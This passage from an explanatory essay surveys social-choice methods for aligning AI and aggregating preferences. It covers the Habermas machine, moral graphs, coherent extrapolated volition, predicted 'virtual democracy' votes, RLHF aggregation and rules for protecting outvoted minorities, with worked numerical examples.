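Researchers at Google DeepMind went further and had a language model draft the group's position. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described the system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named the system after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that legitimate decisions depend on free and equal discussion.

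Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system then works in rounds:

1. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground.
2. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a draft. The researchers used the Schulze method, which chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise resolves the cycle.
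4. Members criticise the selected draft in writing.
5. The system uses their criticisms to write new drafts and repeats the selection.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. The mediators, however, were not trained professionals. Groups were less divided after the process. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample produced similar results.

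An analysis of the texts found that the revised statements gave a prominent place to dissenters' criticisms. This is encouraging, because a system that aims for approval might simply restate the majority's opinion. But it doesn't give dissenters any more power over the decision. If 80% of a group want to lower the voting age, a statement can describe the other side's worries fairly and still recommend lowering it.

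The fall in division is harder to interpret. The system is designed to find a statement that people will endorse, and Luskin and colleagues expect this kind of task to make opinions converge. A vague statement may also win approval because each side reads it differently. Participants didn't talk to each other, and the system didn't check their claims, so a group could agree on a well-written statement based on a shared mistake. A fairer comparison with deliberative polls would measure what participants learned and whether they still held their new opinions months later.

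### Asking for values and reasons

The methods described so far ask people which statements or options they support. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), by Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, proposes asking them why. People who want different replies from a chatbot may still recognise each other's reasons.

To build a "moral graph", a chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI should respond to a difficult request, such as one for advice about abortion. It keeps asking why until it can describe the participant's value, meaning what they think the AI should pay attention to. Participants then read about someone who moved from one value to another in the same situation, and judge whether that person became wiser. Each judgement that they did adds an arrow to the graph from the first value to the second. The system gives priority to the values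 that people tend to regard as wiser.

In the dangerous hobby example, Priya might want a frank reply because she values people's freedom to take risks, while Sara wants a refusal because she doesn't want anyone to get hurt. Both might think it wiser to help people understand a danger well enough to decide for themselves. That would favour the reply with warnings, which neither of them put first.

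Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 Americans on three questions. About 89% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the resulting graph was fair, even if their own value was not ranked highest. These figures are impressive given how bitterly Americans disagree on the questions. But participants were judging the process, and might have felt differently about a chatbot that told their daughter something they opposed.

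The chatbot also writes the descriptions, so it may attribute to people a more agreeable value than the one they hold. Votes about wisdom can also go wrong in the same ways as other votes. Majority judgements can form a Condorcet cycle, and separate votes on reasons can lead to the discursive dilemma.

### Judgements that nobody has expressed

The most ambitious proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI system. The system would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree.

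Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Someone who wants the diamond asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B respects what he wants better than giving him box A. In this case, the correction is easy to justify because he would accept it as soon as he looked inside.

Most political and moral disagreements can't be settled by looking inside a box. If a system predicts that Sara would favour frank replies after a thousand years of reflection, she has no such way to check the prediction. If she objects, the system could treat her objection as evidence that the prediction is wrong, or as a sign that she hasn't reflected enough. A system that always does the second can't use objections to correct its mistakes.

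Developers could test a more modest version by predicting how people will answer after a deliberative poll, then holding the poll and comparing the results. Sahrani did something similar with existing data from America in One Room, a deliberative event for American voters before the 2020 presidential election. In his model, people move towards a weighted average of the opinions in their group. The model predicted that liberals would change their views most, but conservatives did. It also made people converge too much, removing extreme opinions that real participants kept. The model was simple and used data from 247 people, so a better one might succeed. But even an accurate forecast of opinions after a weekend would not show that the same method works for a thousand years of reflection.

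There may also be no single answer to predict. Yudkowsky's definition includes what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", so a system would have to simulate them influencing each other. In the simulations by Rafiee Rad and colleagues, the result depends on who speaks first, even though everyone follows the same reasonable rule. If the order in which people hear arguments affects what they conclude, someone has to choose an order, and that choice may decide the result. Yudkowsky anticipated part of this problem and wanted the system to give less weight to wishes that it can't predict reliably, or that would be hard to explain to the person as she is now.

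The evidence also doesn't suggest that reflection removes disagreement. In the polls List and colleagues studied, people learned a great deal and agreed slightly less. A supporter of Yudkowsky's proposal could reply that a weekend is too short, and that disagreements about facts should eventually disappear. But people might still disagree about values. Priya and Sara, for example, could know everything about the hobby's dangers and still differ over how much risk an adult should be free to take.

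If idealised people still disagree, the system can't always avoid choosing between them by holding back. If a chatbot withholds its answer, Sara gets the refusal she wanted. The system could instead follow a large majority of idealised wishes, but then it needs an aggregation rule, and Arrow's theorem applies to idealised rankings too. Yudkowsky also discussed letting one person, a "Last Judge", look at the predicted outcome and veto it. This would let a real person check the system, but that person's unidealised judgement could then block what the system predicts everyone else would want.

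## Can a system vote for people by predicting their preferences?

Software can learn how individuals tend to choose and then cast predicted votes for them, an approach called virtual democracy. It works best for narrow, frequent decisions, when each person has already answered many similar questions. But prediction errors can change the winner, and even an accurate prediction lacks some of the authority of a real vote.

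### From comparisons to predicted votes

*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives more detail about the food donation system described earlier. Each voter compares roughly 100 pairs of organisations, and for each pair sees the type of donation and seven facts about each organisation, such as its distance from the donor and when it last received food. The system then fits a model to each voter's answers. A common type of model gives each feature a weight and scores an organisation by the weighted sum of its features. For each new donation, the system predicts how every voter would rank the organisations and combines the rankings using the Borda count.

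The donors, recipients, volunteers and employees who vote decided among themselves how much weight each group should have. Anyone who clicks on a recommended organisation can see its average position in each group's predicted rankings.

### One model for everybody

The shortcut mentioned earlier, using one model with everyone's average weights, can change the outcome. Suppose two drivers and a social worker must choose between a pantry and a shelter. The pantry scores one point higher for closeness, and the shelter one point higher for need.

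| | Weight on closeness | Weight on need | Preferred recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driver | 2 | 1 | Pantry, by 1 |
| Second driver | 2 | 1 | Pantry, by 1 |
| Social worker | 0 | 5 | Shelter, by 5 |
| Average model | 1.33 | 2.33 | Shelter, by 1 |

The pantry wins the predicted vote two to one, but the shelter scores higher under the average model. Averaging the weights has the same effect as averaging everyone's scores, so stronger preferences count for more. However, the social worker's weight of 5 may mean only that she answers more consistently than the drivers do.

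*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* uses a single combined model of people's preferences for self-driving cars. Its data are 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each, collected by the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a car with failed brakes should hit. Kahng and colleagues combine the individual models because a car has no time to evaluate over a million of them. After that, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. For the kinds of model in the paper, the option with the highest average score wins, or ties for first place, under any rule that treats voters and options equally and never penalises extra support. Combining the models therefore settles the conflicts between people before the final "vote".

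Fourteen answers give little information about one person's views on 20 types of character, including doctors and dogs. Combining many people's answers reduces random error but hides disagreement. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* found in experiments that, when countries' preferences differed, using proportional voting rules to combine a separate model for each country produced fairer outcomes than using one global model.

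Kidney exchange is a more limited application. Rachel Freedman and colleagues asked 289 online workers to compare eight simplified types of patient, and used the answers to give each type a weight. Their system doesn't hold a vote; it first maximises the number of transplants and uses the weights only to break ties. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* criticises the use of these weights as measures of social benefit. People who choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time don't necessarily consider the young patient's transplant nine times as valuable.

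### Comparing methods in four domains

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, compare several ways of combining preferences. They summarise a system by its impact, which lists how much more of each feature the system's choices deliver on average than coin tosses would. To calculate a person's welfare, they multiply each entry by the weight that person gives the feature and add up the results.

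Total welfare is highest when the system always follows the average model, but this gives people a reason to exaggerate. If one driver answered as though she preferred the pantry by 5 points instead of 1, the pantry would win. A random dictatorship picks a person at random and follows her preferences. This removes the incentive to exaggerate, because a person's answers count only if the system picks her. A majority vote on each pair of options also removes the incentive.

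The random dictatorship would choose the shelter only a third of the time, although the shelter gives the three people more total welfare. The table shows how much of the highest possible welfare this method loses on real data, and how well individual models predicted answers the researchers held back.

| Domain | People in the prediction test | Comparisons per person | Correct predictions | Welfare lost by random dictatorship |
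|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 77 | 480 | 87.8% | 15.7% |
| Language model responses | 2,387 | 57 | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| Food donation | 19 | 45 | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 200 | 69 | 60.1% | 41.8% |

The Moral Machine models are poor stand-ins for individual voters, since guessing would be right half the time. These 200 people had answered about five times as many questions as the average visitor. For food donation, Kahng and colleagues report about 90% accuracy, but with roughly twice as many comparisons per person. The welfare figures come from the fitted models, and nobody asked the participants how satisfied they were with the decisions.

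Wojtowicz and colleagues also study a system trained in the standard way on pooled comparisons, which chooses between two responses using the trained model's probabilities. They prove that if it faces the same mix of questions as in training, it gives each person the same average welfare as a random dictatorship, which picks a random annotator for each question and copies her answer. In the data on language model responses, both of these methods and the average model left some people worse off than coin tosses would. Setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone prevented this but lowered average welfare.

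### Which voting rules tolerate errors?

Kahng and colleagues studied how prediction errors affect different voting rules. In their model, a predicted ranking is less likely the more pairs of alternatives it puts in the wrong order, so the system more often swaps alternatives that are close together in a person's ranking than ones that are far apart.

Their example of how errors can mislead a majority reuses the earlier rankings of three chatbot replies by 100 people, in which 51 rank A over B over C and 49 rank B over C over A. If the system reverses two replies that are next to each other in a person's ranking 10% of the time, then under this model it reverses the person's first and last choices about 2% of the time.

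| | With true rankings | With predicted rankings |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer A to B | 51% | 47% |
| Borda score of A | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Borda score of B | 0.745 | 0.715 |
| Borda score of C | 0.245 | 0.276 |

Reply A loses its majority over reply B. The 51 people rank the two replies next to each other, so A loses about five of their votes. The other 49 rank C between B and A, so A gains only about one of theirs. Adding more people in the same proportions just makes the wrong result more certain. The Borda count still ranks B first, A second and C third.

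Kahng and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can affect every rule that follows the pairwise majorities whenever they form a consistent ranking. They include the Schulze method, which the Habermas machine applies to predicted rankings. With the Borda count, if one alternative's score is clearly higher than another's, the probability of reversing them falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 alternatives, errors also became rarer as the gap between the scores widened.

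This makes the Borda count reliable at reproducing its own result, but it doesn't show that the Borda count is the right rule. Someone who thinks A should win because 51 people prefer it to B will object to the Borda result even when every prediction is correct. The analysis also assumes that the system predicts everyone equally well.

### Language models as voters

Language models can predict opinions on proposals written in ordinary language, without a fixed list of features. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested this on 267 people who compared policies from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They trained six models on half the participants and tested them on the other half. LLaMA-2 predicted 77% of choices correctly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 70%. These models are now several generations old, so the figures don't show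 what current systems can do.

The models did better than a simple rule that assumes people always choose their own side's policies. When left-wing participants chose one of Lula's policies over a policy that wasn't in his programme, each of the six models predicted at least 80% of the choices, compared with 71% for the rule. But the order of the options affected the predictions, and in some cases a model gave the same answer in both orders less than 70% of the time.

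In this test, the models received only a short profile of each new person, such as age, sex, education, location and political views. Two people with the same profile would get the same predicted vote even if they disagreed. Such a system represents a type of person, so holding an unusual opinion would not change someone's predicted vote. Gudiño and colleagues estimated the group's overall preferences better when they also used some of each person's own choices.

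All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education better than people without one. The gaps remained when the researchers trained the models on equal numbers from each group, so a shortage of examples from some groups doesn't fully explain them.

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) instead used a language model's predictions to select five statements to represent a whole group. They collected 100 Americans' opinions on abortion policy, and the model wrote new statements and predicted how well each would express each person's view. They proved that the selection would be proportional if the predictions were perfect, then tested the predictions separately. Finally, they asked 100 other people to judge the five statements, and 84 felt that the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or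 "exceptionally".

### When the system predicts some people better than others

Suppose 55 people prefer a new cycle lane, 45 prefer to keep the parking spaces, and a system predicts everyone's vote.

| Accuracy for the 55 | Accuracy for the 45 | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 53 to 47 for the cycle lane |
| 90% | 70% | 63 to 37 for the cycle lane |
| 70% | 90% | 57 to 43 for the parking spaces |

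If a fraction *s* of people prefer the cycle lane, and the system is right about a fraction *a* of them and a fraction *b* of the others, it predicts that support for the lane will be *sa* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*). In the last row, this is 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.43.

If the system predicts both sides with the same accuracy, above 50%, the expected majority narrows but doesn't reverse. When accuracy differs, each person's vote in effect counts in proportion to how far the system's accuracy for their side exceeds 50%. If the system predicts one side with 70% accuracy and the other with 90%, a person on the first side has half as much influence as a person on the second. In the last row, the 55 people therefore have less influence in total than the 45 (55 × 0.2 = 11, against 45 × 0.4 = 18).

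Changing the voting rule can't solve this problem, since the Borda count and majority rule give the same result with two alternatives. A developer who knows both accuracy rates can correct the total by calculating (0.43 − 0.1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.55. But to measure those rates, she has to ask a sample of people what they prefer. If the sample is large and representative, she could use it as an opinion poll instead.

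### Does a prediction have a vote's authority?

People don't have time to vote on everything. In *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, Grandi (2018) notes that only 8% of eligible voters took part when Madrid asked residents about renovating one of its main squares. He proposes "voting avatars", software agents that would learn citizens' views and vote on their behalf, including on major political questions. When a charity must place a donation before it spoils, the realistic alternative to predicted votes may be letting one employee decide. Predicted votes at least give donors, recipients and volunteers some influence.

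A system can predict someone's vote without having her consent. A close friend might predict Priya's vote correctly 95% of the time, yet we wouldn't let the friend vote for her without permission. A vote gives Priya the power to decide, including the power to surprise people who know her well. She could consent to the arrangement as a whole by appointing a system to vote for her and keeping the right to dismiss it. The food charity's voters came close to this, since they answered questions for a system they knew about and helped to set its rules. Moral Machine visitors did not, because the website was originally meant to study how people make ethical decisions, and researchers later realised that they could use the answers to automate decisions.

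People also change their minds. In the kidney data, participants gave a different answer to 6.9% of repeated questions. Some of these changes may be careless mistakes, which a model could help smooth out. Others may reflect new information or further thought. After a deliberative poll, for example, a system trained on the participants' earlier answers would keep voting for their old preferences. Regular retraining would help, but a model can't account for a new reason that isn't in its data. If a volunteer learns that a pantry throws away half its food, her model will keep recommending the pantry until someone adds that information.

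Voters also sometimes have to answer for their votes. A member of a hospital committee should be able to explain why she put one patient ahead of another. If a model votes for her, its weights may explain the prediction, but she may never have considered or accepted those reasons. This objection is weaker for a secret ballot, where citizens don't have to justify their votes. Even there, someone should be responsible for running the system and correcting its mistakes.

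The case for predicted votes is strongest when decisions are frequent, similar and easy to reverse, and when people have agreed to the system. It is weaker for elections, where taking part is much of the purpose, and for decisions that officials must justify. Grandi leaves open how much autonomy voting avatars should have and what legal status to give their decisions.

### Review, override and abstention

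Grandi's proposal lets citizens review and correct their avatars. He imagines a citizen called Sylvia, who discovers that her avatar suggested voting against extra visas for refugees from Mars because it relied on dubious sources she had read out of curiosity. She discusses the matter with it for five minutes, which corrects the avatar and helps her work out her own view. On most days, though, she ignores its daily message.

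Occasional review catches few individual errors. If a system casts 1,000 votes for Sylvia with 90% accuracy, about 100 will be wrong. Checking 20 at random will find about two of them. But if 50 people each check 20 votes, the 1,000 checks will usually measure the system's overall accuracy to within about two percentage points. They can also reveal large differences in accuracy between groups. People should give their own answer before they see the prediction, because otherwise they may just accept it.

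An override lets a person replace a predicted vote before it counts, but it changes the result only if enough people notice and correct the errors. In the last row of the cycle lane example, the system assigns the wrong vote to an average of 16.5 of the 55 people and 4.5 of the 45. If people on both sides correct errors at the same rate, more than 58% of those with a wrong vote must correct it for the cycle lane to win. The Madrid turnout suggests that expecting so many corrections is optimistic. People with more free time may also correct their votes more often, which would bring back the unequal participation that predicted votes were supposed to reduce.

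A system could also abstain when it is unsure of someone's preference, but this may not help unless it asks that person instead. Suppose its 70% accuracy for the 55 comes from predicting half of them with 90% accuracy and guessing about the rest. The guesses split evenly, on average, so removing them doesn't change the 14-vote lead for the parking spaces. If the system asks those people directly, the cycle lane wins by about 57 to 43. A charity may have time to ask people, but this isn't possible in an emergency such as a car's brakes failing.

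People are sometimes undecided. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose between pairs of patients who needed a kidney. One group had to pick a patient, while the other could also choose to flip a coin. The more popular patient in each pair received 83% of the votes in the first group. In the second group, this patient received 89% excluding coin flips, but 77% if each flip counted as half a vote for each patient.

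The two groups' results differed significantly under both ways of counting. People may choose a coin flip because both options seem bad, because each is better in a different way, or because they don't want to decide who gets a kidney. A system trained only on forced choices can't learn any of this, and it may cast a confident vote on behalf of someone who would rather not vote at all. Developers could let people decline to choose and ask them why, but would still have to decide how the system should use the answers.

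## How can an outvoted minority be protected?

A group can give a minority a veto, a share of the decisions, more influence over the questions it cares about most, or a separate outcome. Each remedy has drawbacks for other people, and some can also protect a minority that already has too much power. Even a system that predicts everyone's votes perfectly can leave the same people outvoted every time.

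### Losing one vote and losing every vote

Suppose 100 people share a chatbot and vote on ten questions about how it should behave. The same 60 people disagree with the same 40 each time. Majority rule lets the larger group decide all ten questions, while proportional treatment lets it decide six and the smaller group four. The table also shows what happens if every vote splits 60 to 40 but the people on each side change at random.

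| | Wins for each of the 60 | Wins for each of the 40 | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, fixed sides | 10 | 0 | 600 |
| Majority rule, changing sides | 6 on average | 6 on average | 600 |
| Proportional treatment, fixed sides | 6 | 4 | 520 |

Suppose 100 people vote on ten issues and split 60 to 40 each time. If chance determines who is in the minority on each vote, a person's chance of losing all ten is about 1 in 10,000. If the same 40 people are always in the minority, they lose every vote under majority rule. Proportional treatment would let them decide four of the ten issues, but people would get the outcome they voted for 520 times in total, 80 fewer than under majority rule.

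The 40 are a persistent minority. *How to Justify Democracy to the “Constant Losers”* (2019) examines the view that such a group has no complaint if the procedure is fair, just as the losers of a fair game have none. A common measure of voting power is the probability that a person's vote would be decisive if everyone else voted at random. It seems to support this view because it is the same for all 100 people.

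If 60 of 100 people reliably vote together, each of them has 59 allies, which is an advantage even though everyone has only one vote. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that treating other people's votes as random ignores this power of numbers. Abizadeh concludes that strict majority rule can conflict with political equality, so institutions that limit it, such as federalism, aren't necessarily undemocratic.

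The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues instead that a democratic vote has authority because giving everyone an equal say publicly treats them as equals. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, he says the same principle also limits that authority. On this account, the 40 can object if their losses show that the group treats their interests as less important than other people's.

A simpler argument is based only on the results. If each extra win matters less to someone who already has several, the tenth win for the 60 does less good per person than the first win for the 40.

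None of these arguments helps someone who keeps losing votes on questions with a right answer, since she might just be bad at algebra.

### How training can make things worse

A chatbot can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so it could in principle give each bloc's preferred reply in proportion to the bloc's size. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one reply and 40% prefer another. The Bradley–Terry model then scores the first reply about 0.41 points higher. If the original model gives each reply half the time, then with a moderate penalty for drifting from that model (s = 1 in the earlier formula), the trained model gives the majority's reply 60% of the time. With a weaker penalty, this rises to 88% (s = 5) or 98% (s = 10).

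The gap widens when the minority is underrepresented among annotators. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to generalise from a small sample of annotators to a much larger population. If the minority makes up 40% of users but only 10% of annotators, the trained model gives the majority's reply 90% of the time even with s = 1.

Averaging people's models can also shrink a minority's influence. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed the method that *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* used to combine preferences about self-driving cars. They imagined two groups whose members all have the same preferences as the rest of their group. Each group's weights on the features of an accident form an arrow, and the wider the angle between the two arrows, the more decisions the groups disagree about. The average arrow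 lies between them, closer to the majority's. The minority's share of the disputed decisions is

(angle between the majority's arrow and the average) / (angle between the two groups' arrows).

If a minority of 40% disagrees with the majority on half of all decisions, their arrows are at right angles and the average arrow is 33.7° from the majority's. The minority therefore wins 33.7/90, or 37%, of the disputes. The table applies the formula to other cases.

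| Decisions the groups disagree about | Disputes won by a minority of 40% | Disputes won by a minority of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 39% | 18% |
| One-half | 37% | 16% |
| Two-thirds | 34% | 12% |
| Five-sixths | 26% | 6% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

Under averaging, a minority does worst when it strongly disagrees with the majority, because opposite weights cancel out and leave only the majority's surplus. In the example of ten decisions, averaging would give the minority of 40 nothing, just as majority rule does.

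Strategic reporting makes this worse. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always choose a report that makes the average match its own true preferences, whatever weights the minority reports. The majority therefore wins every dispute in any stable outcome, where neither group could gain by changing its report. For a minority of 40%, a stable outcome exists only if the groups disagree about less than roughly 77% of decisions. Otherwise, each group always has a reason to change its report in response to the other's.

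These results come from a simplified model, which assumes that alternatives vary equally in all directions and that people report their weights directly. Visitors to the Moral Machine website had little reason to answer strategically, so the results for honest reports are more relevant to them.

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* likewise reports that training a single model on equal amounts of data from each country didn't make it share decisions between them. The model was trained on 100 answers from each of 197 countries. In 84% of decisions, it chose the same alternative as a simple count of the first choices of separate country models. The experiment deliberately used alternatives that caused disagreement, so this figure doesn't describe typical decisions.

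*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to American opinion-poll questions with those of 60 demographic groups. Some models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal and well-educated people, and the models represented people over 65 poorly. Those models are now old. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) later surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 language models.

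Neither study shows that outvoting in the training data caused the gap. The original training text, the choice of annotators and the developers' own policies all affect a model's answers. The group a model favours may not be a majority, since well-educated liberals are a minority of Americans.

### Supermajorities and vetoes

If every change needs two-thirds support, the 60 can't impose anything on the 40. But neither bloc can pass anything, so all ten policies stay as they are. If seven of the existing policies suit the 60, the 60 keep those seven. The result depends on which policies were in place before the vote, and the rule doesn't help a minority that wants to change an unfair policy.

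The threshold for passing a change determines which minorities are protected. If a change needs two-thirds of 100 votes, a bloc of 40 can stop it, but a bloc of 30 can't, because the other 70 votes are enough to pass it. Giving a named group a veto can protect it even if it is very small, but someone has to decide which groups get one.

Software may not have a neutral status quo. If a chatbot may answer a question only when two-thirds of people approve, it refuses whenever opinion is more evenly divided, which protects only the people who want refusals.

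### Sharing decisions in proportion

Proportional rules give each group a share of the decisions instead of a veto. One of them, sequential Phragmén, is based on a method that the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed in the 1890s. In effect, each decision counts against the people who get their way, and the rule favours people who have had less counted against them so far.

Suppose each decision adds 120 points to its supporters' totals, split equally among them. A win then adds 2 points for each of the 60 or 3 for each of the 40. The rule picks the side whose members would have the lower total afterwards. In this table, ties go to the 60.

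| Decision | Total for each of the 60 if they win | Total for each of the 40 if they win | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | The 60 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | The 40 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | The 60 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | The 60 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | The 40 |

The pattern then repeats, so after ten decisions the 60 have won six and the 40 have won four. Everyone has paid 12 points.

The rule also works when groups overlap or agree only some of the time, and nobody has to name the groups in advance. It guarantees a property called proportional justified representation. If a fraction α of the people support a common alternative in a fraction β of the decisions, at least one of them must approve of the outcome in a fraction αβ of all decisions, rounded down to a whole number of decisions. If the 40 agreed among themselves on only five of the ten questions, they would be entitled to two wins (0.4 × 0.5 × 10).

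This guarantee can be weak, because a decision counts as a win for the group even if only one member likes it. Suppose two people out of four both always support A, but one also likes B and the other also likes C. Over eight decisions, the pair is entitled to four wins. Choosing B twice and C twice would meet the guarantee, but each person would like only two of the results. A stronger condition, extended justified representation, requires at least one member of the pair to like four or more.

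*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* compares three rules, which need different amounts of information.

| Rule | What it needs to know | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Votes so far | Proportional justified representation |
| Method of equal shares | Votes so far and the total number of decisions | Extended justified representation, but only for groups that agree every time |
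| Proportional approval voting | All the votes in advance | Extended justified representation |

The method of equal shares gives everyone the same budget and, for each decision, chooses the alternative that costs its supporters least per person. In the example, the 60 win the first six decisions and run out of money, and the 40 win the last four. If the group stopped after six decisions, the 40 would have won none.

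Proportional approval voting gives a person 1 point for their first win, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, then chooses the set of decisions with the highest total. Suppose 100 people are split 60 to 40 on each of ten decisions. Letting the majority win all ten scores about 176 points, while giving the majority six and the minority four scores about 230. Finding the highest total can take too long when there are many decisions, but a faster version that makes one improvement at a time has the same guarantee. A chatbot can't use either version for questions that nobody has asked yet.

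Proportional treatment may lower the average number of wins per person less in practice than in the example, because real groups agree about many things. The researchers applied these rules to ballots from elections in 15 counties in California and Colorado, where people had voted on many offices and proposals at once. Proportional approval voting distributed wins more equally than choosing the most popular option each time, and it hardly reduced the average.

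These rules treat all decisions as equally important, so the 40 might win four trivial ones and lose the six that matter to them. Small groups may also have to wait, since five people out of 100 aren't entitled to any of the first ten decisions. No proportional rule of this kind is safe from strategic voting. For example, a voter may withhold support from an alternative that will win anyway, to save her influence for later. Whoever sets the order of the questions may also be able to manipulate the result.

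A random dictatorship removes the incentive to lie and is also proportional on average. As Feffer and colleagues explain, it gives a minority of 40% a 40% chance of having its preferences followed. If the group draws a new person for each of the ten decisions, the minority wins four on average but has a 17% chance of winning two or fewer. If one draw settles all ten, it has a 60% chance of winning none. Feffer and colleagues also consider taking the median of each weight. This stops individuals from gaining by lying, but in their model the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

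### Several statements instead of one

Sometimes a group can publish several positions instead of choosing one. In the experiment on abortion policy by Fish and colleagues, each of the five selected statements represented 20 of the 100 people. Their method guarantees another form of justified representation. If the predictions are correct, no 20 people would all rate a statement that was left out above a certain level while all rating their assigned statements below it.

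This keeps the views of a minority of 20 from being lost in a bland summary. But a list of statements only describes what people think, and some decisions allow only one outcome. A chatbot can present five views on abortion, but it can't both answer and refuse the same request, and a legislature can't pass five incompatible laws.

### Putting the worst-off group first

A developer could instead maximise the satisfaction of whichever group is least satisfied. Suppose a frank reply gives each of the 60 a satisfaction of 10 and each of the 40 a satisfaction of 4, while a cautious reply gives everyone 6. The frank reply has the higher average, 7.6 against 6, but the rule favours the cautious reply because it is better for the worst-off group. Each of the 60 loses 4 points so that each of the 40 can gain 2.

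Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to language models in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They sort annotators into groups by their answers, fit a reward model to each group, and train the language model to raise the average score of the lowest-scoring group. In their tests, this improved results for minority groups by over 33% without harming majority groups. Some of those groups wanted different but compatible things, such as a positive tone and a short reply. If one group wants the model to answer a question and another wants it to refuse, improving results for one group worsens them for the other.

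The method guarantees that no other policy would give the worst-off group more, according to the learned scores. It ignores group size, so if satisfaction is the number of decisions won, a minority of two people would get five out of ten, just as the 40 do. The scores must also be comparable between groups, but a 4 from one group's reward model may not mean the same level of satisfaction as a 4 from another's.

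### Separate models

If people don't need the same outcome, a system can give them different ones. One user's chatbot can be frank and another's cautious, and neither user has to outvote the other. With perfect personal models, the 60 and the 40 could each get their way on all ten questions.

Such models need data about each person, which raises privacy concerns and favours people who use the system most. Building the models from shared components reduces the data needed from each person. But if nearly all the data come from the majority, those components may not include anything that matters only to the minority, in which case combining them differently won't help.

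Personal models also can't settle decisions that affect everyone. Two pedestrians can't each choose how the same car will brake. Even a private reply can harm someone else, for example by helping its reader stalk an ex-partner.

### Votes that express strength

A minority may care much more than the majority about a few decisions. Under quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl helped develop, each person has a budget of credits and uses v² of them to cast v votes on a question. Each extra vote on a question takes more credits than the last, so people have a reason to save their credits for what matters most to them.

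Suppose everyone has 100 credits for the ten questions. If they all spend 10 credits per question, each person casts about 3.16 votes on each one, and the 60 win every time by about 190 votes to 126. But the 40 could instead spend 25 credits on each of four questions, which would give each of them five votes per question and win them those four by 200 to about 190.

This protection depends on what the majority does. If the 60 know which four questions the 40 have chosen, they can move most of their credits to those questions and still win all ten. The method therefore works best for a minority that cares intensely about questions the majority cares little about, and it guarantees nothing to a minority that cares equally about every question. It also gives people a reason to open fake accounts, because each account can buy its own first votes, which take fewer credits than later ones.

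### Agreement across camps

Community Notes gives less weight to a rater's approval when the rater's outlook explains it. Unlike a two-thirds rule, it can therefore block a note that 90% of raters support if nearly all of them come from the same camp. This lets a minority camp keep the majority from adding its own slanted notes to posts.

However, this gives the minority no notes of its own. If the 60 and the 40 disagree completely about ten proposed notes, none should appear. Having no note is the status quo, and it benefits whoever wrote a misleading post. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research organisation, reported in 2025 that over 90% of the notes that volunteers proposed on X were never published. Many of those may have been poor or attracted few ratings, so the figure doesn't measure how many useful notes the rule blocked.

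The Borda count also tends to favour compromises, but this helps a minority only if the available alternatives include one.

### Who decides what counts as a group?

Vetoes for named groups require a list of groups, and whoever writes it has considerable power. The experiment with Moral Machine data used countries, so a small country counted as much as India, and each country's average hid the minorities within it. If every recognised group has one vote, groups also have a reason to split. The 60 could register as two groups of 30 and outvote the 40 by two to one.

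Proportional rules are less open to this. Two groups of 30 are entitled to three decisions each, for the same total of six as before. These rules also protect any group whose members support the same alternatives, including groups that nobody thought to list. But people may suffer the same discrimination and disagree about the remedy, in which case they can't be identified as a group from their votes.

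Systems that learn the groups from data have a similar weakness. MaxMin-RLHF can recognise a minority only if it has enough answers from that minority, and the developer usually has to decide how many groups to look for. Community Notes identifies the main division among its raters. If that division is between left and right, the system may not protect a religious minority with members on both sides.

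Minorities may also need more than a better formula to be heard. Hobbs (2017), in *Democratic Theory and Constitutional Design*, asks how institutions can enable minorities to have their interests heard in government. Feffer and colleagues recommend discussion alongside voting. Discussion can reveal a group that the designers overlooked, though its members may still lose the vote.

### Protecting people who are already powerful

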